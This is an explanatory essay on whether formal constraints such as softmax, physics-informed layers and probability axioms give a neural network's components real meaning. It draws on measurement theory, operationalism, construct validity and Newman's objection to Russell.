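# When formal structural constraints make a learned model's internals meaningful

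## What it means to constrain a network, and what a label adds

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of arithmetic. In a network that recognises animals in photographs, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the outputs are scores, one for each kind of animal. Layers of units lie in between. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The units' values for a given input are called the network's activations. A training procedure starts the weights at random, then repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the ones the trainers wanted.

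The loss usually depends only on a network's outputs, so training leaves open what any hidden unit represents. Engineers who want to check or correct a network would much rather have parts with names. Such a named part, or component, can be an output, a hidden unit, a whole sub-network, or a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of activations. One way to get components is to impose a structural constraint, which is a requirement that part of the network obey the rules, or axioms, of a mathematical object that people already understand. For example, the axioms of probability require that no probability be negative, that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one, and that the probability of "cat or dog" equal that of "cat" plus that of "dog", if an animal cannot be both. Similarly, Hamiltonian networks make one of their numbers follow the rules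 that energy follows in mechanics.

People impose a constraint hoping that it will also give the component its intended meaning, so that a number that must obey the rules of probability will measure how likely something is. Sometimes it does. In other cases the label is nominal, meaning that the component does not behave as its name implies. Knowing how the component came to satisfy the axioms helps to tell these cases apart.

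### Built in, penalised or discovered

The surest way to enforce a rule is to choose an architecture, the fixed layout of the network's arithmetic, that cannot break it. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) describes a unit named for the rate at which a physical system generates entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, this rate cannot be negative. The unit's last step is the softplus function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which is positive for every number z. So the unit obeys the second law for every input and every setting of the weights, including the random ones it had before training. This guarantee is useful to an engineer, but the output would be positive even if the unit had learned nothing about entropy.

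A looser method is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as the outputs stray from the rule. Training then balances the penalty against accuracy, using a coefficient chosen in advance to weight the penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that this turns a requirement into a trade-off, and they give a small example in which no coefficient works. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x, for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below one half. The answer is 30 degrees. If a penalty replaces the requirement, so that the task is to minimise cos x + c sin x, no value of c gives that answer. For any c below 1 the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin x is 1 and the rule is broken. For any c above 1 it is at 0 degrees, which obeys the rule but makes cos x larger than it needs to be.

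*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods. The researchers trained networks to predict two quantities, 8x³ + 5 and 2x − 1, for x between 1 and 2, and they also knew an equation linking the two. One network trained on the data alone. Another had a penalty for violating the equation, with a coefficient of 100. The third had a projection layer, a final step that moves the raw outputs to a nearby point where the equation holds. On data held back from training, the average violation was 9.13 for the plain network, 0.124 with the penalty and 0.000000035 with the projection layer. The penalty reduced the violation, but the network trained with it had a mean squared error of 607, compared with 123 for the plain network and 76 for the projected one.

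So a built-in rule can improve predictions as well as guarantee compliance, at least where the rule is true. Another task in the same paper shows, perhaps unintentionally, why that condition matters. The target is y = x², again for x between 1 and 2, and the constraint is that y may not exceed x, although x² is never below x on that range. At x = 2 the right answer is 4, but a projection layer that works as designed will cause an error by holding the output at 2 or less.

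Methods also differ in how far their guarantees extend. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *CAffNet* that penalties "offer no guarantee of satisfaction", whereas the layer they propose satisfies the constraint for all inputs. A method that meets a constraint exactly during training may still violate it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues concede about the approach they prefer.

Networks can also develop structure that nobody imposed. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, only to predict the next symbol in strings generated by a simple random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update all three after every symbol. Because the three probabilities sum to one, they can be plotted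 as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For this process, the points an ideal observer visits form an intricate fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the ideal observer's probabilities, and the fractal appeared in the map's output.

A fitted map can make a result look better than it is, so the controls matter. The pattern emerged gradually over training, which rules out the architecture as its source. When the researchers shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input, the best map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. In a second process, some of the observer's distinct states predict the same next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely followed the distances between the observer's beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed the next-symbol predictions much less well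 (0.31). The axioms' appearance here is evidence about the network because they might not have appeared. The 2026 paper *Beyond Neural Collapse* collects studies of a simpler case, in which networks that learn addition on a clock face arrange the numbers in a circle without being instructed to.

### What softmax guarantees

The most common structural constraint is softmax, though it is so familiar that few people think of it as a constraint. Nearly every network that chooses among categories ends in softmax, which replaces each score z with e^z and then divides by the total. For example, if the scores for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing by that total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These numbers are positive and sum to one, so it is natural to read them as the model's degrees of belief, with 66.5% for cat.

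But softmax turns any scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, which satisfy the axioms equally well but assign the cat a much higher probability. An untrained network with random weights also produces valid probability distributions, and the same formula could divide a budget among three departments. Summing to one is therefore no evidence that the numbers are degrees of belief.

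The probabilistic reading had a better basis than the arithmetic. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) traces that reading to work by Richard and Lippmann in 1991 and to the way softmax fits with maximum likelihood, a form of training that rewards a network for giving high probability to the right answer. This is a reason to expect the outputs to behave like probabilities after successful training, on data like the training data, but whether they do has to be tested. The usual test is calibration, which *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2018) defines as the requirement that of N predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, for example, exactly 0.8N should be right. Many accurate networks fail this test badly, though their confidence scores usually still carry some information. In one deliberately difficult case in the 2021 paper, softmax confidence distinguished familiar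 from unfamiliar inputs with a score of 84%, where guessing would score 50%.

### Rain, sprinkler and G0034

Anyone can at least compare softmax outputs with the world, but labels deeper inside a model are harder to check. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that they mislead even in models known for their clarity. His post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) uses a causal diagram of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. Arrows run from "season" to "sprinkler" and "rain", from both of those to "wet", and from "wet" to "slippery". The mathematics doesn't use these words, though they make the diagram look transparent. The same diagram and code could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced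 the names, every calculation would come out the same, but the reader would no longer know what the model is about.

Wentworth sees the whole problem of interpretability as connecting a model's internal quantities to things outside it. Finding a unit that responds reliably to trees is evidence of such a connection, but a node labeled "tree" in a diagram shows only what the programmer hoped it would represent.

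Drew McDermott objected to suggestive labels in 1976 in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", an attack on the habits of AI research at the time. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the central passage. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics". He also gave the example of a small network in which HAPPINESS is a kind of STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the claim becomes that happiness is a G1073, which is less appealing. Eliezer Yudkowsky retold this example in *Truly Part of You*, where he remarked that deleted English names "don't grow back" and used the phrase "suggestively named lisp tokens"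 (Lisp was the programming language of much early AI research). Wentworth's post uses almost the same phrase.

McDermott put the burden of proof on whoever does the naming, but he did not hold that every such name is false. Sometimes the burden can be met. If a calendar sets the "season" node and a sensor on the valve sets the "sprinkler" node, those connections are a reason to use these labels rather than random strings. Labels are harder to justify for quantities that the model computes itself, which in a learned network include nearly everything between the input and the output.

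A later commenter on Wentworth's post accepted the argument but rejected the title. In the commenter's example, a probabilistic model needs M unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the smaller model is obviously easier to understand, even without labels, but if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, nobody understands either. Another commenter doubted that the gap would often be large, since a structured model stays small only when people already understand the process well or when the data are too noisy for a more complex model to help.

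Both sides are right, because they have different kinds of understanding in mind. If the nodes in the five-node diagram had random strings for names, a person could still follow it and work out on paper how much less likely one node becomes when another is switched off. Structure makes a computation easier to follow, which helps a lot when someone has to find a fault. But following the computation can't reveal whether the second node represents rain. That depends on how the node's values relate to the weather, which the diagram doesn't show.

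### Four checks on a label

If neither the axioms nor the name can settle what a component stands for, four checks can mostly settle it. The component should track what its label names, and it should carry no other important information. The rest of the model should use it to represent that thing. The component should also stay the same when someone retrains the model or puts it in new conditions.

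Philosophers and neuroscientists have arrived at similar lists. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how several fields talk about representation and found four recurring aspects: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful, its format may be usable, and the system may use it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask that a language model's beliefs be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. Their coherence standard includes obeying the probability axioms. They find coherence insufficient alone because they expect many structures inside a model to satisfy it roughly.

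Tracking requires a standard of error as well as correlation. A tree detector that actually responds to green will work in summer and fail in a leafless wood. We can call that failure a mistake, rather than a correct report of how little green there is, only if we already have some reason to say the detector is about trees. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore includes the possibility of misrepresentation among three criteria for representation, along with information and use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies these criteria to a network that judges whether two faces have the same expression. If the relevant part of the network treats two different expressions as alike, and this makes the final answer wrong, it is natural to say that the part misrepresented the faces.

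The requirement that a component carry nothing else is less obvious. Suppose a unit named "rain" is near 0.9 on wet days and near 0.1 on dry ones, but its second decimal place encodes the day of the week, and later layers use it. The unit tracks rain very well, but explaining the model's decisions by the weather alone will still be wrong. Baker and colleagues mention a related ideal in machine learning, minimality, which means that a representation holds the information the task needs and nothing else. The danger is greatest in concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute their answer from those predictions alone, so any extra information must be carried by a unit labeled as a concept.

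A model can represent a concept with a clear structure and still not use that structure in a related calculation. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents the months of the year in a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. It does the addition with the same 28 units in one layer that it uses for ordinary sums. The evidence comes from copying activations from the month question into a plain addition problem, after which the model tended to answer with the sum, 14 (or, oddly, 114), and never with a month. The circle cannot be found at the point where the model combines the two inputs, but it appears there several layers later.

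Of these things, how a component behaves after retraining is the easiest to test and perhaps the easiest to forget. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the same network design, trained from a different random start, can give different softmax probabilities for the same input. If one run reports 0.9 and the next 0.6, at least one of those numbers partly reflects the random start. New conditions raise a further problem, because a network trained only on cats and dogs will still divide all its softmax probability between cat and dog when shown a photograph of a bridge. Some variation between runs is harmless, as when two thermometers use different scales. Uniqueness theorems establish exactly how much variation a given set of axioms permits, by proving how far the numbers in a description can change while still fitting the observations.

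## What satisfying a set of axioms fixes, according to measurement theory

Uniqueness theorems come from measurement theory, the study of when numbers can faithfully describe things that are not numbers. Hermann von Helmholtz laid its foundations in 1887, and Otto Hölder published improved axioms in 1901. The modern version, the representational theory of measurement, developed largely in psychology, where critics doubted that the field's numbers measured anything. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971) set it out in *Foundations of Measurement*, and their *Introduction* explains it using the example of straight, rigid rods.

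### Rods laid end to end

Suppose someone has a box of rods and no ruler. They can line up two rods at one end and see which extends beyond the other. They can also lay rods end to end to make a longer one. Before any numbers are assigned, the rods, the comparison and the joining already form an empirical structure, which is a set of objects with relations that people can observe.

Measuring the rods means giving each one a number so that one rod gets a larger number than another exactly when it extends beyond the other. Two rods laid end to end must also get the sum of their separate numbers. A mapping that preserves relations in this way is called a homomorphism. To construct one, a person can lay many copies of a short rod in a row, which the marks on a metre stick represent. If a rod extends beyond 480 one-millimetre copies but not 481, its length is between 480 and 481 millimetres.

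This works only if the rods satisfy certain axioms. If a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a must be longer than c. Adding the same rod to each of two others must not reverse their order, and the way the rods are grouped must not matter. Two rods together must be longer than either alone. Enough copies of any rod, however short, must together be longer than the longest rod. This is called the Archimedean axiom. Most of these axioms can be tested, but Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, list the Archimedean axiom as not directly testable. However many copies have fallen short, one more might be enough. Hölder's representation theorem guarantees that a suitable assignment of numbers exists if the axioms hold and the supply of rods is rich enough.

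There is always more than one way to assign numbers that represent the objects. Suppose three rods have lengths 2, 3 and 5, so that the first two laid end to end match the third. Doubling the numbers to 4, 6 and 10 preserves both order and addition, since 4 + 6 = 10. Squaring them to 4, 9 and 25 preserves order but not addition, since 4 + 9 = 13.

The uniqueness theorem for rods shows that multiplying every length by the same positive constant is the only change that always gives another valid assignment of lengths. Ten copies of the 5-rod laid end to end are longer than 16 copies of the 3-rod but shorter than 17. Since the lengths of joined rods must add, the ratio of the 5-rod's length to the 3-rod's must be between 1.6 and 1.7. A hundred copies of the 5-rod are longer than 166 copies of the 3-rod but shorter than 167, which narrows the range to between 1.66 and 1.67. Using more copies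 narrows the range around 5/3 as much as anyone likes. The same argument fixes the ratio for every pair of rods, so two people who measure correctly can differ only in their choice of unit.

That argument works only with many copies. With only the three rods, the numbers 1, 4 and 5 fit the observations as well as 2, 3 and 5. Krantz and colleagues give a larger example, in which comparing five rods and a few of their combinations yields seven inequalities. Any solution to the inequalities is an acceptable set of lengths. The inequalities establish only that the shortest rod is more than half as long as the second shortest. A small set of data can therefore satisfy every additive rule without narrowly constraining the numbers.

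The choice of addition is partly a convention. If the three rods get the numbers 4, 8 and 32 (2 raised to the power of each length), then multiplication represents joining, since 4 × 8 = 32, and no information is lost. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, describe a case from physics. Velocities could be put on a scale where they add, but the speed of light would then be infinite. Physicists prefer to keep velocity equal to distance divided by time, so in relativity they combine velocities u and v by the formula (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. Combining half the speed of light with half the speed of light then gives 0.8 times the speed of light.

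### What survives a change of numbers

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed classifying scales by their admissible transformations, the changes that lose no information about the things measured. The rods show how the main types differ.

| Scale | Admissible changes | What 2, 3 and 5 may become | A statement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | 4, 9, 25 | The third is the largest |
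| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, then add any number | 5, 7, 11 | The second gap is twice the first |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | 4, 6, 10 | The third is 2.5 times the first |
| Absolute | None | 2, 3, 5 | The third is 5 |

Mineral hardness on the Mohs scale is ordinal. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, because its zero point was chosen by convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6. Counting gives an absolute scale, and so does probability, since certainty always has probability 1.

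Stevens concluded from this that a statement about measured values is meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every admissible transformation. Suppose a network has learned only to put essays in order of quality, so that its scores are ordinal. One student's two essays score 1 and 6, and another's both score 4. The second student has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. Squaring every score is admissible because it leaves the order of the essays unchanged, but it gives the first student an average of 18.5 and the second 16. The comparison of averages is therefore not meaningful under Stevens's rule. Narens and Luce caution, however, that nobody has worked out exactly when staying true or false under every admissible transformation is enough to make a statement meaningful.

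### The same axioms for length and weight

The axioms determine a good deal about the numbers but much less about what the numbers measure. Suppose a lead rod is 2 units long and weighs 6, and a pine rod is 3 units long and weighs 1. Glued end to end, they make a rod 5 units long that weighs 7. Both the lengths and the weights add, even though the pine rod is longer and the lead rod is heavier. Length and weight both satisfy every axiom in the list, and Narens and Luce say that duration and electric charge have the same structure. Probability has much the same structure, with "more likely than" in place of "extends beyond".

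One set of numbers represents lengths and the other weights because they come from different comparisons. To compare lengths, people laid the rods side by side and saw which extended further; to compare weights, they put the rods on a balance and saw which pan dropped. The formal theory takes these comparisons as given and provides no way to recover from the numbers what people chose to compare or how.

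A structural constraint in a neural network usually fixes only how the network's numbers relate to one another. For example, an engineer can design a network that scores each object in a collection and outputs the sum of the scores. The output for two collections together will always equal the sum of their separate outputs, even when the weights are random. The engineer may call the output "total length", but the addition rule would hold just as exactly if the scores followed weight, price or nothing in particular. In the rod example, someone observed that the axioms held and inferred that additive numbers existed, whereas the network's numbers are additive by design, without anyone having compared the objects.

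Training can supply the missing comparison. Suppose people lay out pairs of collections, see which extends further, and train the network to give that one the higher output. If the network then predicts new comparisons correctly, its output is connected to length. With enough varied comparisons, the uniqueness theorem also applies, and the scores must be close to lengths in some unit. Varied comparisons are also needed to justify calling the output length. If all the rods came from one iron bar, the longer collection would always be heavier, and we couldn't tell from correct answers whether the network had learned length or weight. Adding a few rods of lead and pine would let us tell, because a longer collection could then be lighter.

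### Conjoint measurement

Many things people would like to measure can't be laid end to end as lengths can. A listener can say which of two tones is louder, but can't stack one sensation of loudness on another. In a 1940 report, a majority of a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science declared fundamental measurement (measurement that does not depend on having measured something else first) impossible in psychology for this reason. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published an algebraic theory that avoided this objection. The economist Gérard Debreu had proved a similar result in 1960.

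Their method, additive conjoint measurement, needs only an ordering of combinations. Suppose a listener hears a tone in each ear and ranks nine combinations from quietest (1) to loudest (9):

| | Right soft | Right medium | Right loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left soft** | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Left medium** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Left loud** | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The hypothesis is that each ear contributes separately to loudness and that the contributions add on some scale. If so, the loudness order of the left-ear tones should not depend on the right-ear tone, and vice versa. This axiom, called independence, holds here because the ranks rise along every row and down every column.

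The ranking violates another consequence of additivity, an axiom called double cancellation. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the contributions of the soft, medium and loud tones in the left ear, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are those in the right. Since the combination ranked 3 is louder than the one ranked 2, L₂ + R₁ must exceed L₁ + R₂. Since 8 is louder than 7, L₃ + R₂ must exceed L₂ + R₃. Adding these inequalities and cancelling the shared terms leaves L₃ + R₁ greater than L₁ + R₃. But the listener ranked L₃ + R₁ at 5 and L₁ + R₃ at 6. No contributions could produce this ranking, so the listener's loudness is not additive across the ears. Narens and Luce give a version of the axiom for combinations that match exactly, called the Thomsen condition.

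Someone who only fitted an additive model to the table would probably be satisfied with it, because the best-fitting row and column contributions account for 96% of the variation in the ranks. The only sign of a problem is that the model gives 5.33 to both combinations ranked 5 and 6, which looks like ordinary noise.

A poor fit can also mislead, because data that an additive model fits badly may become additive after rescaling. Volumes of 1 and 10 litres, filled with liquids of density 1 and 10 kilograms per litre, have masses of 1, 10, 10 and 100 kilograms. An additive model fits these masses badly, but their base-10 logarithms are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which add perfectly, and taking logarithms preserves their order. The conjoint axioms concern only the order, so they already allow for such a rescaling. Corstjens and Gautschi (1983) compared tests of the axioms with measures of fit in an experiment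 on how people combine three factors into a preference. The candidate rules were x + y + z and x(y + z), and the two approaches gave a number of conflicting diagnoses.

Passing a small test is weak evidence, though. There are 42 ways to rank the nine combinations in a three-by-three table so that the ranks rise along every row and column, and only 6 of them violate double cancellation. Larger tables are much less likely to pass by accident. But *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) points out, following *Foundations of Measurement*, that a finite set of data can pass the tests of individual axioms and still have no numerical representation. The only way to be sure that one exists is to write out every inequality in the data and check whether they have a common solution.

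Even when all the axioms hold, more than one numerical representation is possible. When only the order of the masses is known, squaring both the densities and the volumes gives an equally good representation. For example, a volume of 2 at density 3 has a mass of 6, and a volume of 1 at density 5 has a mass of 5. After squaring, the products are 36 and 25, so the order is the same. Density looks like a ratio scale only because physicists measure volume separately, by combining volumes, which fixes the exponent at 1 and rules out squaring.

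Conjoint measurement is useful for studying networks because data can violate its axioms. But a network whose architecture adds one contribution for the left ear to another for the right will satisfy double cancellation on any input, so passing that test shows nothing about hearing. If a network that was free to combine the two in any way passed on a large table, the result would reveal something about what it had learned, much as the fractal of beliefs did in the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained. Researchers can also test the listener's own rankings before building additivity into a model of them.

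### Michell's criticism, and the replies

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued that psychologists mostly skipped this kind of test and built instruments on the assumption that the attributes they wanted to measure were quantities. According to Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, an attribute is a quantity if its degrees stand in additive relations to one another. Whether a given attribute meets this condition is an empirical question, and scientists must test it before building an instrument because the answer may be no.

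The habit began with Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in 1860. Fechner found series of stimuli in which each was just noticeably stronger than the one before, and treated each step as one unit of sensation. But equal steps are units only if differences in sensation add up, which Fechner thought too obvious to need evidence. Michell describes an experiment that could have tested it. A listener compares the gaps between three sounds f, g and h, ordered from loudest to softest, with the gaps between another three, i, j and k. If the listener judges the gap from f to g equal to the gap from i to j, and the gap from g to h equal to the gap from j to k, then for the gaps to add, the listener must also judge the gap from f to h equal to the gap from i to k. Distances along a line must satisfy this condition, but a listener's judgments might well violate it.

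Stevens later gave the habit a definition, describing measurement as the "assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rule", and afterwards added that any rule would do. He drew on operationalism, the view that a concept means only the procedure used to apply it. Michell found 44 books in a university psychology library that defined measurement, and 39 followed Stevens's pattern. None of the 44 came close to the definition used in physics, where to measure is to estimate the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. By Stevens's definition, an untrained network measures any attribute its programmer chooses, because it assigns numbers to inputs by a definite rule.

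The survey is good evidence that psychologists neglected the question, but it does not show that intelligence or loudness fails to be a quantity. Michell praises the mathematics of conjoint measurement for providing decisive tests, and his complaint is that it inspired few experiments. In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff had attributed the same neglect more to the theory itself, citing its difficult mathematics, its trouble with errors in data and its lack of demonstrated results. Michell considers that explanation incomplete, because people who accept Stevens's definition see no reason to run the tests, however easy they are.

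Error is a serious problem even for rods. If a person cannot see differences under a millimetre, rods of 100, 100.6 and 101.2 millimetres will each seem to match the next, but the last will look longer than the first. If matching rods must get equal numbers, no assignment of numbers can fit all three observations. Philosophers of measurement have complained more broadly that the theory leaves out accuracy, calibration and most of what happens in a laboratory.

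Baccelli (2018) replies in *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint* that the theory was never meant to describe laboratory procedures. It studies measurability, meaning whether a set of observations could come from a quantity of a given kind, and this can be studied without any procedure for assigning the numbers. In one of his examples, a listener hears one sound as louder than another only when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. A theorem specifies which patterns of judgement are compatible with this model. For instance, if the listener hears a as louder than b, and b as louder than c, then a and c must be more than two thresholds apart, so no fourth sound can be indistinguishable from both. A single listener who reports such a sound refutes the model, even if nobody knows how to calculate the loudness values.

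Baccelli also cites a theorem by Theodore Alper and Louis Narens about attributes that vary continuously. If no degree of the attribute has a special place in the structure, and if fixing finitely many values is enough to fix the whole scale, then the scale must be ratio, interval or a type in between. Baccelli knows of no procedure that yields the intermediate type. The theorem therefore covers possible kinds of measurement, not only those for which people have methods.

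Rizza defends the theory on nearly opposite grounds, as a working part of experimental science. In one experiment, listeners heard two sounds and produced a third that seemed halfway between them in loudness. The result depended on which sound came first. An ordinary average does not depend on order, so a theory of this kind of judgement has to use some other operation. Narens also derived a condition that people's numerical ratings of loudness must satisfy, and experimenters then tested it successfully. These examples answer the charge that the theory is of no use in research. But they come from the study of sensation, where comparisons are easy to arrange, so they do little to show that the theory is useful for attributes such as intelligence.

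Rizza concedes that physicists seldom establish that something is a quantity by checking axioms on raw comparisons. Michell makes a similar point about temperature and density, which people can't lay end to end as they can rods. The evidence that they are quantities is entirely indirect: it comes from the success of theories that relate them to other things people can measure.

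## Operational definitions, construct validity and Newman's objection

Indirect evidence of this kind takes a long time to build up. It would be quicker to define a word by a test, so that the word applies to whatever passes. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something like this for all of science in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), and Stevens drew on his operationalism.

### Defining a concept by its measurement

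Bridgman studied matter at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every known gauge broke down in that range, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant there. His general answer was that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Hasok Chang traces the history of this idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). For example, people measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler, and the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. By Bridgman's rule, these are two concepts and strictly need two names. Where both methods work and give the same results, scientists may keep one name, but only for convenience.

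If we define "belief" as any output that satisfies the axioms of probability, then every softmax output is a belief, even in an untrained network. Nobody can show that the label is wrong, but "this network has beliefs" now means only that some of its outputs obey the axioms, which its designer already knew. We normally also expect a belief to change with the evidence and affect what the believer does, for example, but this definition gives us no reason to expect either.

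The rule about two operations also causes trouble. Suppose a language model's softmax output gives a probability of 0.9 to the answer "Paris", but the model writes that it is 60% sure when asked. A strict operationalist has to reject the seemingly natural question of which number is closer to what the model believes, because the two procedures measure different concepts.

Philosophers soon raised both problems in general form. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method of measurement defines a concept, the method is automatically valid. Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endless separate concepts of length and temperature, when it aims for a simple and unified account of nature. Bridgman later admitted that his slogan was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He also fell out with the psychologists who had adopted it, and wrote privately of Stevens in 1936,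 "I have rather washed my hands of him".

Chang gives up the theory of meaning but keeps Bridgman's warning about extending a concept to new domains. In the 18th century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks in great heat, and used the shrinkage as a scale that began at red heat, beyond the range of any mercury thermometer. People wanted the readings in degrees Fahrenheit, so Wedgwood converted them using the expansion of silver, over a range that overlapped with both scales. The conversion put his air-furnace at 21,877 °F.

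The chemist John Frederic Daniell could tell that some of Wedgwood's figures were wrong. They put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times red heat, but anyone who had used a silver crucible knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Observations of burning fuel and melting silver are not temperature measurements, but they gave "temperature" enough meaning in the new range to show that a thermometer's readings there were wrong. A softmax output has no built-in range limit, so we need evidence beyond its arithmetic that the numbers a cat-and-dog network gives for a picture of a bridge still mean what they did for pets.

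Bridgman also thought a quantity was physically real only if scientists could detect it in several distinct ways. He accepted stress inside a solid body on these grounds, but rejected the electric field because scientists could detect it only through the force and charge that define it. If the axioms alone define "belief", it would also fail Bridgman's test.

### Agreement with the right measures, and difference from the wrong ones

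The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl built on the idea of several routes to one quantity in their 1955 article "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests". Researchers can't compare an anxiety questionnaire with anxiety itself, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging such a test by whether its scores relate to other measurements as a theory of anxiety predicts. The scores should agree with other measures of anxiety, such as ratings by clinicians who haven't seen the scores (convergent validity), and differ from measures of other things, such as reading ability (discriminant validity). A questionnaire that mainly measures how well people understand long sentences may give very consistent scores, but it isn't a valid measure of anxiety.

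*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies these standards to text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent documents. Researchers often compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Many then label a low similarity as, for example, "novelty", a practice the paper calls "measurement by renaming".

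Suppose an embedding has one part for the concept of interest and another, ten times as long, for the topic. Two documents with the same topic and exactly opposite concept parts have a cosine similarity of (−1 + 100)/101, or 0.98. Two documents with identical concept parts and unrelated topics score 1/101, or 0.01. Anyone who used the score to measure the concept would get both cases backwards. Real embeddings may be worse, since ordinary training on text doesn't force the concept and the topic into separate parts.

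Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that propose measures of social concepts and judged that 11 fully showed their measure to be reliable. Only one fully showed convergent validity, and none fully showed discriminant validity, though 11 made a partial attempt. These are coarse judgements of what the papers reported, and no second set of raters repeated them independently, but the gap between reliability and the two kinds of validity is large.

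They also tried their tests on short comments that people had labelled for emotion. A score for gratitude, computed from embeddings, separated the grateful comments from the rest very well. A summary of each comment's vocabulary, meant to capture its topic, explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and punctuation alone explained only 2%. It is unclear how much of the 78% reflects a flaw in the score, because "thanks" is both a word in the vocabulary and good evidence of gratitude. The score also wrongly marked a comment beginning "Yeah thank you you ungrateful" as grateful, which is better evidence of a problem. It seems to depend more on words of thanks than on the emotion.

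Close agreement between two measures can be misleading if they share a flaw. A classifier for toxic language may agree with human raters because both wrongly label African American Vernacular English as toxic. Similarly, a "belief" output may agree with a model's stated confidence only because both depend on how familiar a question's wording is. A useful test would vary the wording and the evidence separately.

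A pattern of agreement between tests may also fail to show which test measures what. Suppose three new tests, named for anxiety, anger and boredom, each correlate at 0.5 with the other two. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three tests, and the correlations fit all of them equally well. Choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how the people who took the tests behave.

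### Newman's objection

The mathematician Newman (1928) had already turned this difficulty into a general argument in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, a reply to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell held that we know our perceptions directly, but know only the structure of the world that causes them.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that the relation in one system holds between two members exactly when the relation in the other holds between their partners. Newman's example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line is a very different relation from knowing each other.

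On Russell's view, we can say only that some relation gives the external world a certain structure. Newman answered that this is true of any collection with the right number of members. In Russell's logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so we can always choose pairs that produce the structure.

Three objects are enough to see this. Take the lead rod (length 2, weight 6), the pine rod (length 3, weight 1) and a thin iron rod (length 5, weight 4). Someone says that a certain relation puts them in order, but doesn't say which relation. There are six possible orders, and each has a relation to match:

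| Order | A relation that produces it |
|---|---|
| Lead, pine, iron | Shortest to longest |
| Iron, pine, lead | Longest to shortest |
| Pine, iron, lead | Lightest to heaviest |
| Lead, iron, pine | Heaviest to lightest |
| Iron, lead, pine | Alphabetical order |
| Pine, lead, iron | Reverse alphabetical order |

For any three objects, in any order, some relation produces that order, since even an arbitrary list defines a relation. If we are told only that some relation orders the objects, we therefore learn only how many there are. By contrast, "from shortest to longest, the order is lead, pine, iron" specifies the relation and could easily have been false.

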